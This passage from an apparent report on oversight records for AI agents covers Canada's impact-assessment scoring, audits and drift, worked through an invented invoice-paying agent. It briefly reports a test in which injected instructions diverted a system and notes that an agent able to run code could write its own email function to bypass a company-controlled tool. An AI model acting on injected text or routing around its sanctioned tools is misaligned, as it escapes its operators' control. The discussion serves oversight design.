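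The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, dated May 2026, describes a questionnaire that a department fills in first. Its 65 questions about risk give a raw score of up to 169. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover measures that reduce the risk. If the department earns at least 80% of those points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, determines the impact level.

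| Impact level | Score | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| III, high | 51–75% | A person must make the final decision |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | A person must make the final decision |

The last column follows the directive's 2023 version. According to the current tool page, human involvement still increases with the level. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the later amendments, kept the distinction between Levels II and III. It also proposed that people take part in quality assurance at the lower levels and be able to override the system, and that departments document these overrides.

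The scoring is transparent, but it can produce odd results. Suppose a system has a raw score of 95, or 56%, which puts it at Level III. With 62 points for mitigation, its score falls to about 81, or 48%, which puts it at Level II. Under the 2023 rules, a person would no longer have to make the final decision, even if none of the mitigation measures would catch a wrong decision before it took effect.

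Severity also has a limited effect on the score. The 20 questions on impact, which include reversibility, are worth 52 points in total. The maximum score on all of them would bring a system to only 31%, so even a system that could cause severe and permanent harm needs points from other parts of the questionnaire to reach Level III. Under the tool's instructions, departments choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, which lowers the score when the question is about risk.

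### Publication, review and updates

A department completes the assessment at the start of the design phase and repeats it before the system goes into use, to check that the answers match what it built. It publishes the final results in English and French on the government's open data portal. Privacy officials are to see the assessment before publication, and the department must consult its lawyers from the concept stage.

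The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that systems at Levels II to IV also need a peer review. The 2023 directive required review by at least one qualified expert at Level II and at least two at Levels III and IV, and the department had to publish the review or a plain-language summary. It also required approval from the department's deputy head at Level III and from the Treasury Board at Level IV. The Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer oversees compliance.

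Departments must update the assessment at intervals they choose and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The tool page suggests more frequent reviews for systems that are at the two highest levels, have many clients or cases, or operate in a fast-changing environment.

This is closer to Green's proposal than most rules because it combines a written justification with expert review and publication. But the system doesn't need public approval. Green also surveyed policies that included an earlier version of the directive, and found that none required testing people and the algorithm together before deployment. During the directive's third review, people consulted by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat asked it to improve the quality of the assessments and examine whether the existing requirements work.

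### Can an outsider follow a published assessment?

Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* is a published assessment of a task similar to paying invoices. It covers an AI assistant for clearing a backlog of federal employees' pay cases, starting with a group of cases more than a year old. The assistant collects the data on a case, compares them with pay policies and recommends what to do. Pay staff then decide every case. The department released the assessment in April 2024 and modified the record in March 2025, so it predates the current questionnaire.

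An outsider can follow much of the record. The form shows the points for each scored answer, and the deduction for mitigation lowers the raw score from 54 to 46, which gives Level II. The department explains that staff lose time looking up information by hand and the backlog keeps growing. It considered alternatives without automation. It rates the effects of a wrong decision as likely reversible because staff can correct a transaction.

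The reasons for the oversight are much harder to find. Level II allowed the system to decide cases without direct human involvement, so the department chose a stricter arrangement than it had to. It describes the choice as a way to combine human insight with machine efficiency, but it doesn't compare this with an alternative, such as closing simple cases automatically, in its account of the decision process. Its answers about the decision and its impact also don't include the assistant's error rate or the share of errors that staff notice. The department does report that staff spent 22% less time on one type of case. The saving may come from quicker lookups, as the department intended, or from less checking.

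Its answers about harm are weaker still. The department expects "little to no impact" on people's economic interests, although the system deals with their pay, and cites possible cost savings and better service as support. It expects a moderate impact on health and well-being because pay staff will have less tedious work. Neither answer covers an employee who is underpaid because of a wrong recommendation, even though the department classifies its clients as particularly vulnerable. An outsider could recalculate the score from these answers, but could not work out why a human decision on every case is the right safeguard or whether it works.

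### Checklists and empirical tests

*Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* describes the Canadian assessment as a checklist-style exercise. Langer and colleagues expect tests of human oversight under the EU's AI Act to fall between checklists and experiments. Typical checklist items would be that the overseer has been told about automation bias, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. An auditor can check these quickly and treat every company alike. However, a clerk who misses every wrong payment could still pass. The list is also never complete, because somebody can always add another item, such as a maximum shift length.

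In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while testers record how many bad outputs the overseers detect and whether they intervene correctly. Testers can also compare two designs, such as two approval screens. The table applies both approaches to the invented office.

| Claim in the record | Checklist question | Empirical test |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks recognise wrong transfers | Has each clerk finished the training? | Plant errors and count how many they stop |
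| Clerks can reject a transfer without a manager's consent | Do the written instructions allow it? | Ask a manager to press for a rejected test transfer, and see whether the rejection stands |
| The payment system blocks unapproved transfers | Is the rule switched on? | Submit a test transfer without an approval |
| The fourth clerk can cancel a payment in time | Is there a cancel button? | Add a simulated bad payment at 15:55 and see whether she cancels it by 17:00 |

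Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for instance by adding an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear result. This would save money, but a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, as it would for the clerk who misses everything. It seems better for companies to decide whether to run an experiment based on the possible harm. A checklist may be enough for reversible actions with small losses.

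Some claims are hard to test either way. A tester can alter an account number and know that it is wrong, but she can't plant an "unfair" ranking of job applicants so easily, because people define fairness in ways that no ranking can satisfy all at once. Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, a company can justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best one possible. Recording the pass mark before the test partly guards against this. If the invented office wrote down that clerks must catch more than 38% of wrong instant transfers, it can't later present 30% as a success.

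### An audit of the invented office

Suppose an internal auditor examines a month of 22 working days in which the office made 8,800 instant transfers under HITL and 2,200 cancellable payments under human-on-the-loop (HOTL) oversight.

She first draws a sample from the bank statement, because the action log may be incomplete. Software can match all 8,800 transfers to their approval records, so she needs the sample only for questions that require judgement, such as whether the invoice supported the payment. If she checks 300 random transfers and finds no failure, she can rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. She could still miss rare problems, so she adds a separate group of risky cases, such as transfers just below £20,000 and approvals that took a few seconds. She leaves this group out when she calculates the failure rate.

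A legal commentary published by Mondaq recommends random checks outside the normal review queue, so that reviewers can't predict which cases someone will examine. It also recommends looking for cases where the agent got the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, the invoice agent might pay the correct amount by copying the total from the invoice without opening the purchase order. The auditor could find this by altering the total on a test invoice.

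Next, she compares the recorded oversight mode with the actual one. Every instant transfer has an approval. But for three of the 22 days, the monitoring log has no record of anyone opening the list of cancellable payments. The office labelled those payments HOTL, yet about 300 of them went out on those days with nobody watching, so she should report those 300 as unsupervised.

Then she checks the assumptions. The software versions match the record, and in a test copy of the system the agent can't edit accounts on file. But the duty roster shows that only two clerks worked on four of the days. Under the record's workload limit, 120 transfers should have waited on each of those days, but the two clerks approved all 400 each day, spending about two minutes on each transfer.

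Finally, she gives a colleague a copy of the record without the chosen mode, the cost totals or the finance director's conclusions, and asks him which mode he would choose. If he can't decide, the record probably lacks a fact or a step in the argument. If he chooses HOTL, they can find the assumption on which he and the finance director differ.

The auditor also recalculates the costs, including those the office left out. According to the record, nobody measured how often clerks reject correct transfers. At £40 for each wrongly delayed payment, HITL would lose its £2.20 advantage per transfer only if clerks held up more than about 5.5% of correct transfers. The auditor could check a sample of rejected transfers to see whether the true rate is near that.

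The four days with two clerks are a bigger problem because the office has never tested whether clerks who take two minutes per transfer still catch more than the break-even 38% of errors. The auditor can conclude that the recorded reasons support HITL on the other 18 days but not on those four. To close this gap, the office would have to either plant errors on short-staffed days to test the clerks or follow its own rules and let the excess transfers wait.

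### Do such records become a formality?

ECNL and Data & Society, two civil society organisations, feared that HUDERIA, a proposed European method for assessing AI's effects on human rights, could become "performative". Assignment records could too. A team might copy last year's reasons into this year's form, and a committee might approve forty forms in an afternoon, without enough time to examine each one.

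New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when a disclosure duty gives the regulated party a lot of discretion. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to obtain a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

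The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because employers have considerable discretion to decide whether their tools are covered. An outsider can't distinguish an employer that hides its audit from one that doesn't need an audit, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

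The law concerns bias audits, so it is only indirect evidence about records of human oversight. But an organisation could easily repeat the law's main weakness. If the team running an agent decides privately which actions need a record, a missing record may mean either that the action is harmless or that nobody considered it. Reviewers should therefore start from a complete list of the agent's tools and permissions. For each action, they can ask for either a record or a signed reason for not having one.

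### Who takes the blame?

Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. In Elish's comparison, blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation, as the crumpling front of a car protects the people inside.

Green cites her work and gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators did make mistakes, but they hadn't chosen the system. Green argues that a written justification would direct attention to the leaders who chose it.

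An assignment record can help or harm the approver, depending on what it includes. The British office's record includes the expected result, 0.8 missed errors a day, and the finance director's acceptance of that risk. One missed forgery is therefore something the company planned for, and isn't evidence of negligence by itself. If the record only named the clerks as the safeguard, every loss would look like a clerk's failure. An investigator should compare the clerk's workload, screen and time on the day with those in the record. The clerk bears some responsibility if she had three minutes and never opened the invoice, but much of the responsibility is her managers' if she had two minutes because a colleague was ill and they let the transfers continue.

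The signature can also create a crumple zone, where someone takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A company might ask a junior "process owner" to accept the remaining risk, although he can't hire another clerk or switch off the agent. The person who signs should be able to do both.

### Does fear of liability make records less candid?

A finance director who knows that a court may read her record has a reason to leave out its weak points. The evidence that people do this is indirect. In the survey by Tang and colleagues, software designers documented the benefits of a design far more often than its weaknesses, even without the prospect of a lawsuit. In New York, nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold for possible discrimination in American employment cases. The tools may have been fair, but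 employers with worse results may also have decided that the law didn't cover them. The optimistic answers about harm in the Canadian pay assessment could also come from leaving out weak points, or the person who filled in the form may have misunderstood the questions.

Leaving a weakness out of the record is also risky. Where a law requires a company to demonstrate compliance, a missing explanation counts against it, and an investigator may find the two-minute approvals in the logs anyway. The finance director is also in a better position if she recorded the weakness and a plan to fix it than if an investigator finds emails showing that she knew about it and didn't record it.

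A company can reduce the pressure by publishing the oversight mode and the main reasons, and giving the detailed test results only to auditors and regulators. This also helps keep fraudsters from learning which forgeries the clerks miss. Some companies may instead route the whole record through their lawyers in the hope of keeping it confidential, but the record would lose much of its purpose if auditors and investigators couldn't read it either.

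If regulators punish a company for a weakness it disclosed and ignore a competitor that disclosed nothing, other companies will learn to disclose less. Reviewers can look for omissions by talking to the people who oversee the agent. If a record has "None" under dissent, the auditor can ask each clerk privately whether they objected to anything.

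## Why do the reasons go out of date, and how can they be kept current?

The reasons in an assignment record depend on facts about the agent, its workload, the law and its overseers, and any of these can change while the record stays the same. The invented British office chose human-in-the-loop (HITL) oversight for instant transfers because the agent got about 0.5% of them wrong, monitoring rarely stopped a bad one in time, and clerks with three minutes per transfer caught 60% of the errors. If one of these facts changes, the payment system will still hold every transfer for a clerk, and nothing in the daily routine will show that the reason for this no longer holds.

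### A new model or tool

A more capable model makes fewer errors, which can weaken the case for approval. But companies tend to give a better agent wider access, and its remaining errors may be harder to spot, so the case can also become stronger. The table below applies the earlier cost comparison to invented figures for a new model, with approval still at £3 per transfer and monitoring at £0.20.

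| Situation | Error rate | Average loss per error | Errors stopped by approval | Errors stopped by monitoring | Cost under HITL | Cost under HOTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.5% | £2,000 | 60% | 10% | £7.00 | £9.20 |
| New model, same payment limit | 0.2% | £2,000 | 60% | 10% | £4.60 | £3.80 |
| New model, higher payment limit | 0.2% | £6,000 | 60% | 10% | £7.80 | £11.00 |
| Higher limit, and errors harder to spot | 0.2% | £6,000 | 30% | 0% | £11.40 | £12.20 |

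With the old payment limit, the better model makes human-on-the-loop (HOTL) oversight cheaper. If the company then raises the limit and the average error costs three times as much, human-in-the-loop (HITL) oversight becomes cheaper again. In the last row, approval still costs less than monitoring, but both are expensive. The company would need a better check than the approval screen alone, such as a phone call to the supplier.

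A company that reviews its records only when its engineers install something would miss a tool the agent made for itself. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent that can run code could write its own function for sending emails, bypassing the email tool the company controls. They call this an emerging risk, since most agents in companies can't run code without restrictions.

The supplier of a model can also update it without any action by the customer, so someone has to watch for new releases. According to IMDA, the team at PwC Singapore that built the report-writing agent does this and manages the updates, instead of leaving them to the people who use the reports.

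### Drift without a new release

An agent's behaviour can also drift, changing gradually even though nobody has installed a new version. Suppose the invoice agent keeps notes on each supplier. After months of clean invoices from the packaging firm, it stops opening the firm's purchase orders. Every version number still matches the record, but the agent no longer does a check that its measured error rate depended on.

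*AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a study by Rath of systems in which several language-model agents work together. Rath found that drift is measurable but does not progress at a steady rate, so a stable first month is weak evidence that the sixth will be stable. The agent's surroundings can also change. If fraudsters learn to copy the packaging firm's invoices, the error rate will rise even though the agent behaves as before.

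Correcting drift can invalidate a company's evidence about its agent. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners, including an architect of defence surveillance systems. In an internal test, injected instructions had made his organisation's system "talk about puppies instead of ships". The only remedy he could offer was a full reset, which would also erase everything the system had learned. If the invented company reset its invoice agent, it would have to measure the error rate again, because the old figure was measured when the agent had its notes.

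### More actions and new uses

If 400 transfers a day become 800 and the same three clerks review them, the time for each review falls from about three minutes to about a minute and a half. The clerks will probably catch fewer errors. Even if they still caught 60%, missed errors would double to 1.6 a day and cost £3,200 a day, twice the £1,600 that the finance director accepted. The average loss per transfer would still be £4, so a report that gave only that figure would not show the increase.

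This problem often arises because an agent works well and people give it more work. They also find new uses for it, which are easier to overlook than new volume. Suppose the British office starts to refund customers through the invoice agent. An engineer can set this up in an afternoon, since a refund is also an instant transfer, and a loosely written rule would cover it. But the clerks have no purchase order to compare with a refund, and the office may never have paid the customer before. The catch rate in the record came from supplier invoices, so it isn't evidence of how well the clerks would check refunds.

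A new use can also bring new legal duties. Data Protection Report notes that performance management is a high-risk purpose under the EU's AI Act. If a manager in the German office set up an agent to rank the clerks by how quickly they approve payments, the company could therefore take on a provider's duties.

### Changes in the law

A legal reason can go out of date as soon as regulators replace the guidance it cites. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) reports that US banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, their long-standing guidance on managing model risk, in April 2026. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, although the agencies have announced that they will ask for information about both. A bank that cited SR 11-7 as its reason for approving an agent's actions therefore can't just cite the new guidance instead.

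In Europe, the duties for high-risk systems stayed largely the same, but their deadlines were delayed by sixteen months for some systems and twelve for others, as Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes. A company that had planned to start human review of job applications on the original date could now wait, unless it had another reason to start.

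The record should keep legal duties separate from the company's own reasons. If a law is the only reason for human-in-the-loop oversight, the company has to reconsider the whole decision when that law changes. But the company can delete the legal reason and keep the oversight if it also saves money or protects applicants.

### Overseers who lose skill or attention

The record for instant transfers relies on three clerks who have paid suppliers by hand. If one of them leaves and her replacement has only ever approved the agent's proposals, the office no longer has the same three clerks whose catch rate it measured. The clerks who stay may also grow tired or bored, or forget what a supplier's usual invoice looks like, although research on whether overseeing agents causes a lasting loss of skill is still limited.

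Most of the practitioners Bosch and colleagues interviewed described organisations in which expertise was eroding or nobody was managing AI's effect on it. One, who works in financial analytics, saw a widening gap between senior engineers, who became more productive with AI, and junior engineers, who lacked the knowledge to check its output. These are opinions, not measurements, but if they are right, an organisation could have good overseers today and struggle to replace them in ten years.

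IMDA adds that people may no longer know how to do critical work by hand when an agent fails. This loss of skill weakens the company's fallback as well as its review, because the company can take a task away from the agent only if a person can still do it.

### What a clean history supports

A record without mistakes, the usual argument for relaxing approval, does not necessarily show that the agent's error rate is low enough for HOTL. Suppose an auditor checks 600 randomly chosen transfers and finds no errors. By the earlier calculation, the error rate is at most about 0.5%, with 95% confidence. For n error-free transfers, this upper bound is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05, the 5% chance of being wrong, is about −3. The true rate could therefore still be 0.4%, and at the office's measured catch rates, approval of instant transfers pays for itself whenever the rate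 is above 0.28%.

The bound also assumes that the checks are accurate. If the only evidence is that clerks found nothing wrong in 600 approvals, and they catch 60% of errors, the bound rises to about 3/(0.6 × 600), or 0.83%. If they catch 20%, it rises to 2.5%. Careless review therefore leaves fewer errors on the agent's record and makes that record weaker evidence of how often the agent is wrong.

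The sample has to represent the work that the agent will do next. If 1% of transfers go to new suppliers, a random sample of 600 will contain about six such transfers. Even if all six are correct, the upper bound on the error rate for new suppliers is about 39%, so the clean history is almost no evidence that the agent pays them correctly. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) calculates that a separate guarantee for a group that makes up 1% of the work requires a random sample about a hundred times as large as the sample needed from the group itself. The auditor would have far fewer transfers to check if they deliberately selected payments to new suppliers.

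Finally, the system must not change. deVadoss says a claim about an AI system's failure rate is valid only for a fixed configuration, a stated mix of cases and a limited period. The configuration includes the model, prompts, tools and memory. When the company installs a new model, the 600 transfers are evidence only about the old one, and the company has no observations from which to calculate a bound for the new one. The old result may be a reason to expect good performance, since vendors usually try to improve their models, but it no longer bounds the failure rate.

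The company can recover some evidence quickly by running old invoices through the new release in a test copy of the system and comparing the results. This would reveal that a model now misreads dates, but not that it is vulnerable to a new kind of forgery, so the company also needs a fresh sample of real transfers. At five minutes per check, 600 transfers take 50 hours, which is a lot of work if the vendor releases a new model every month.

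Repeated testing makes a company more likely to clear an unacceptable release at some point. If it accepts a 5% risk of wrongly clearing each one, and tests twelve such releases in a year, it has a 46% chance of clearing at least one. One remedy deVadoss considers is to halve the accepted risk with each test, but this makes the tests harder to pass. Under the strictest version, the twelfth test would need about 2,260 correct transfers in a row instead of 598. His evidence comes from mathematics and synthetic data, with no real agent or company. Still, a record should show how many releases the company has tested, as well as the test that the latest one passed.

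### A revision of the invoice agent's record

In this invented continuation, the British office takes over another branch's payments on 2 November 2026, and its instant transfers rise from 400 to 800 a day. Over the next two weeks, the office plants 50 errors among these transfers. The three clerks catch 10, so their measured catch rate falls from 60% to 20%.

At £3 per approval, HITL now costs £10 × 0.8 + £3.00 = £11.00 per transfer, which is more than HOTL (£9.20) or no oversight (£10). The hurried reviews may cost less than £3, but even at £1.50 each, HITL would cost £9.50 per transfer, still more than HOTL.

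The formula therefore seems to favour HOTL, but it uses the cost of HITL with a broken review. Monitoring stops only one bad instant transfer in ten, so at the new volume HOTL would let through about 3.6 errors a day and cost the company £7,200, more than four times the loss the finance director accepted. If the office could restore the review's catch rate to 60%, HITL would cost £7.00 per transfer again, so the office could spend up to £2.20 more per transfer on repairing the review before HOTL became the better choice.

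The office could also withdraw instant transfers from the agent. If staff can make each transfer by hand for £6 and get 0.1% of them wrong, the expected loss adds £2 per transfer. The total of £8 is lower than the present cost of either mode but higher than the cost of a repaired review. The comparison has to include the £6 because, as deVadoss shows, a measure that counts only the system's failures will favour withdrawal however much the replacement costs.

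The finance director combines the two remedies. She limits the agent to the number of transfers that three clerks can review properly, and finds another way to handle the rest.

| Entry | Version 1, from 1 September 2026 | Version 2, from 16 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action class | Instant transfers up to £20,000 | The same, but at most 420 a day. About 300 others become cancellable payments, and staff make about 80 by hand. |
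| Evidence on clerks | Caught 60 of 100 planted errors at 400 transfers a day | Caught 10 of 50 at 800 a day. Not yet tested at 420. |
| Rejected alternative | HOTL: £9.20 per transfer, against £7.00 | HOTL for all 800: cheaper than the present review, but missed errors would cost £7,200 a day |
| Workload | 400 × 3 minutes = 20 hours a day | 420 × 3 minutes = 21 hours a day |
| Remaining risk | About £1,600 a day | Up to £3,360 a day at the 20% catch rate; £1,680 if it returns to 60%. Helen Marsh accepted this until 27 November. |
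| Review trigger | Clerks miss more than 25 of the latest 50 planted errors | The same test, using 50 new errors by 27 November. If the clerks fail, the agent stops making instant transfers. |
| Expiry date | 28 February 2027 | 30 November 2026 |

The short expiry date matters because the repair is only a guess. The clerks may have missed the errors because they were rushed, or because they had become careless, in which case three minutes per transfer won't be enough.

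The revision also affects the record for cancellable payments. These payments rise from about 100 a day to 400, and if the fourth clerk's two 20-minute checks grow in proportion, each will take 80 minutes. The check that starts at 16:00 would then end 20 minutes after the bank's deadline for cancellation. She has to start earlier or get help, and this record needs a new version on the same day.

### How approval turns into monitoring

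Nearly all the practitioners in the study by Bosch and colleagues described HITL as the current default, and many expected a move to HOTL. A consultant who had worked on autonomous underwater vehicles wanted people in the loop at the start, but said his industry could "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. In the defence architect's case, national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, so better technology alone wouldn't permit the move.

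The researchers chose participants for variety rather than to represent the industry, so the interviews show what some experienced people expect but not whether relaxing approval is safe. The consultant also described a failure in which engineers had extended an underwater vehicle's autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. In a later test, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop. He concluded that the engineers had bypassed the method that was supposed to justify the autonomy, not that autonomy was a mistake.

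A requirement for approval can also lapse without anyone deciding to relax it. In Tencent's CodeBuddy, according to IMDA, the permission a developer gives the agent to edit files ends with the session, but permission to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command. The developer may grant it to finish one task, and the agent can then run the command without asking for as long as the project exists. The project may later hold customer data and have a different developer in charge.

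CodeBuddy's check for suspicious commands helps only if the software recognises the danger. IMDA's advice on managing change is much stricter than letting a user grant permanent permission with one click, because it treats an adjustment to an agent's autonomy as a material change that may need a full governance review. A company could come closer to that advice by giving every standing permission an expiry date and an owner, and by revoking them all when a project gains access to live systems.

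Other organisations in IMDA's framework relax approval more deliberately. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, lets developers choose a sandbox, an isolated area where a coding agent can run some commands without constantly asking for approval. People check fewer commands, but the sandbox limits the damage a bad one can do. Stability Solutions expects to stop vetting outsiders' messages to its public-facing agent as the agent becomes safer and more reliable. The published account gives no measure of how reliable the agent has to be, so a reader couldn't tell whether the company stopped too early.

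### The 2018 Uber crash

A company can weaken oversight without changing its mode. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Software was driving the car, and one operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over when necessary. Some months earlier, Uber had been putting two operators in each car. Both arrangements were HOTL oversight.

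The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the operator had been looking at her phone, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively and doing too little to prevent automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention because the system usually works. Uber could have reviewed recordings to see whether operators followed the rules, but rarely did. According to the NTSB, removing the second operator made the effects of this weak oversight worse. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its test cars and began to monitor operators' attention in real time.

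Two people in a car can notice each other's behaviour, even if one is mainly there to record data, though the investigators did not establish that a second operator would have prevented the death. An assignment record that described the second operator only as someone who recorded data would have made the job look safe to cut. The entry on overseers should therefore state what each person contributes to safety in practice, and a change in the number of overseers should trigger a review.

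### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

In the EU, a change to a high-risk system can make a record outdated and also require a new conformity assessment. In this assessment, the provider shows that the system meets the AI Act's requirements before selling it. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the Act in effect treats the modified system as a new one, so it must be assessed again.

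If a system continues to learn after its release, however, changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start do not count as substantial. A provider therefore has good reason to plan how oversight might change. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists human oversight among the aspects of a high-risk system where an unplanned change can be substantial if it affects compliance. Suppose the provider of the German office's recruitment agent designed it so that a recruiter approves every rejection. An update that sends rejections automatically and lets her monitor them could then require a new assessment, even if the model stays the same.

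It is hard to say exactly which changes count as substantial modifications. The EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on this in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

*AI Agents Under EU Law* divides changes in an agent's behaviour into three groups. Choosing tools from a documented list is not a substantial modification if the provider anticipated and tested it. Learning that alters the model after release may be a substantial modification if the assessment did not cover it. The hardest case is emergent drift, such as when an agent finds a new way to combine its tools or when its stored memories slowly change what it does.

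The paper's strongest claim is that a high-risk agent can't lawfully go on the EU market if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. A provider has to show that a high-risk agent stays within the behaviour it assessed. Because an agent's behaviour also varies from one run to the next, a provider that doesn't save the agent's state can't distinguish normal variation from real change. It then can't demonstrate that the agent still meets the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness and logging.

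The reasoning is persuasive for an agent with unlimited memory and no saved versions, but the conclusion depends on how strictly authorities read the requirements. No monitoring detects every change, and an authority might accept regular tests with a known margin of error. The paper, from April 2026, also describes the high-risk duties as already binding, but a later law postponed them.

Its argument that the law fits agents poorly is more convincing. Under the Commission's Blue Guide to EU product rules, a software update makes a product new if it changes the product's function or performance in an unanticipated way, the hazard changes or the risk rises, and someone then puts the product on the market or into service. This test suits an update released at a specific time, but it is not obvious how to apply it to an agent that changes a little every day while the same customer uses it.

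The paper recommends saving the agent's tools, memory and rules at regular intervals, comparing its behaviour with the original assessment, and reassessing it when the difference passes a set threshold. The invented company could do this on a small scale even though its invoice agent is probably not high-risk. Each month it could save the agent's notes and test the agent on the same 100 invoices. If three results change, an engineer can load the previous month's notes and see whether the old results return.

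### Dates, events and measured thresholds

IMDA recommends defining what triggers a review, such as a new model or other technical change, a change in the business, worse performance or new regulation. It also suggests grading changes by risk, so that a small change to a prompt gets a lighter review than a new model. This saves work, but a small change can still matter. If an engineer tells the agent to write shorter approval requests, they may omit the one detail that would have let the clerk spot a forgery.

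| What starts the review | Example | Main cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Every record expires on 28 February | People review records whose reasons haven't changed | A change on 1 March can last a year |
| An event | A new model, tool or law, or a clerk's departure | Someone has to watch for each event | Gradual drift, and changes that nobody reports |
| A measured threshold | More than 140 transfers per clerk in a day, or more than 25 of 50 planted errors missed | The company has to collect the data | Anything it doesn't measure, and changes too small to detect |

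Some thresholds show a change much sooner than others. The payment software can count transfers, so the British office could have known on 2 November that its clerks had too many. The catch rate takes longer to measure. If the office planted ten errors a month and the catch rate fell from 60% to 20%, about six weeks would pass before the latest 50 planted errors included more than 25 misses.

Chance also affects the result. If the true catch rate is still 60%, clerks will miss more than 25 of 50 planted errors about 6% of the time, and the office will review the record unnecessarily. If the rate has fallen to 50%, the office will detect the drop only about 44% of the time. A larger sample would make both mistakes less likely, but it would take more months or more planted errors per month.

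It seems best to rely mainly on events and simple counts, which take little time or effort, and to use planted errors to check the most important assumption. A reasonable expiry date might be six months away for a high-volume payment agent and a year away for an agent that books meeting rooms.

### Reversing a relaxation

A company that moves an action class from HITL to HOTL should first write a rule for when to move it back. After a loss, managers may argue that the error was unusual, and a written rule makes that argument harder. The rule could return cancellable payments to HITL if the bank shortens its cancellation period, if nobody opens the monitoring list by noon, or if the monitor fails her test.

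Anyone on duty should be able to restore the human approval requirement at once, while relaxing it again should require new evidence and the signature of whoever accepts the risk. This rule suits a payments office, where an unnecessary return to HITL delays some invoices by a day, but a late return may lose money that the bank can't recover. The rule might have to work differently for an agent that defends a network during an attack, because waiting for approval could be the greater danger.

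Restoring approval also requires enough staff. The fourth clerk spent 40 minutes a day on 100 cancellable payments, but approving them at three minutes each would take five hours. If the company has given the other clerks new jobs, changing the software setting will only leave payments waiting or lead to rushed approvals. The record should name the people who would do the reviews, and the office should practise the change occasionally. The office should also cancel standing permissions, since an action that someone has permanently allowed may never reach the clerks.

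### Keeping superseded records

As with architecture decision records, the company should keep the old version when it writes a new one, and mark the old one with the dates it applied. Similarly, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to describe relevant changes during the system's life in the technical documentation. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns this requirement into questions for providers and suggests recording the date and stage of each change, its justification and the person responsible. An assignment record should also include what prompted the review. Otherwise a later reader can't tell whether the office changed its mode because of a test, a loss or a shortage of staff.

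Nobody should correct the old version to match what the company learned later. An investigator who examines a transfer from October needs the reasons that applied in October, including any that turned out to be wrong.

The new version should record both when a condition failed and when the company responded. In the British office, the workload passed its limit on 2 November, but version 2 did not begin until 16 November. About 8,000 instant transfers went out during those ten working days. Each has an approval record and a link to version 1, so a routine audit would find nothing missing. With both dates in the history, the office can identify these transfers and check them again, starting with those to suppliers it had never paid before.
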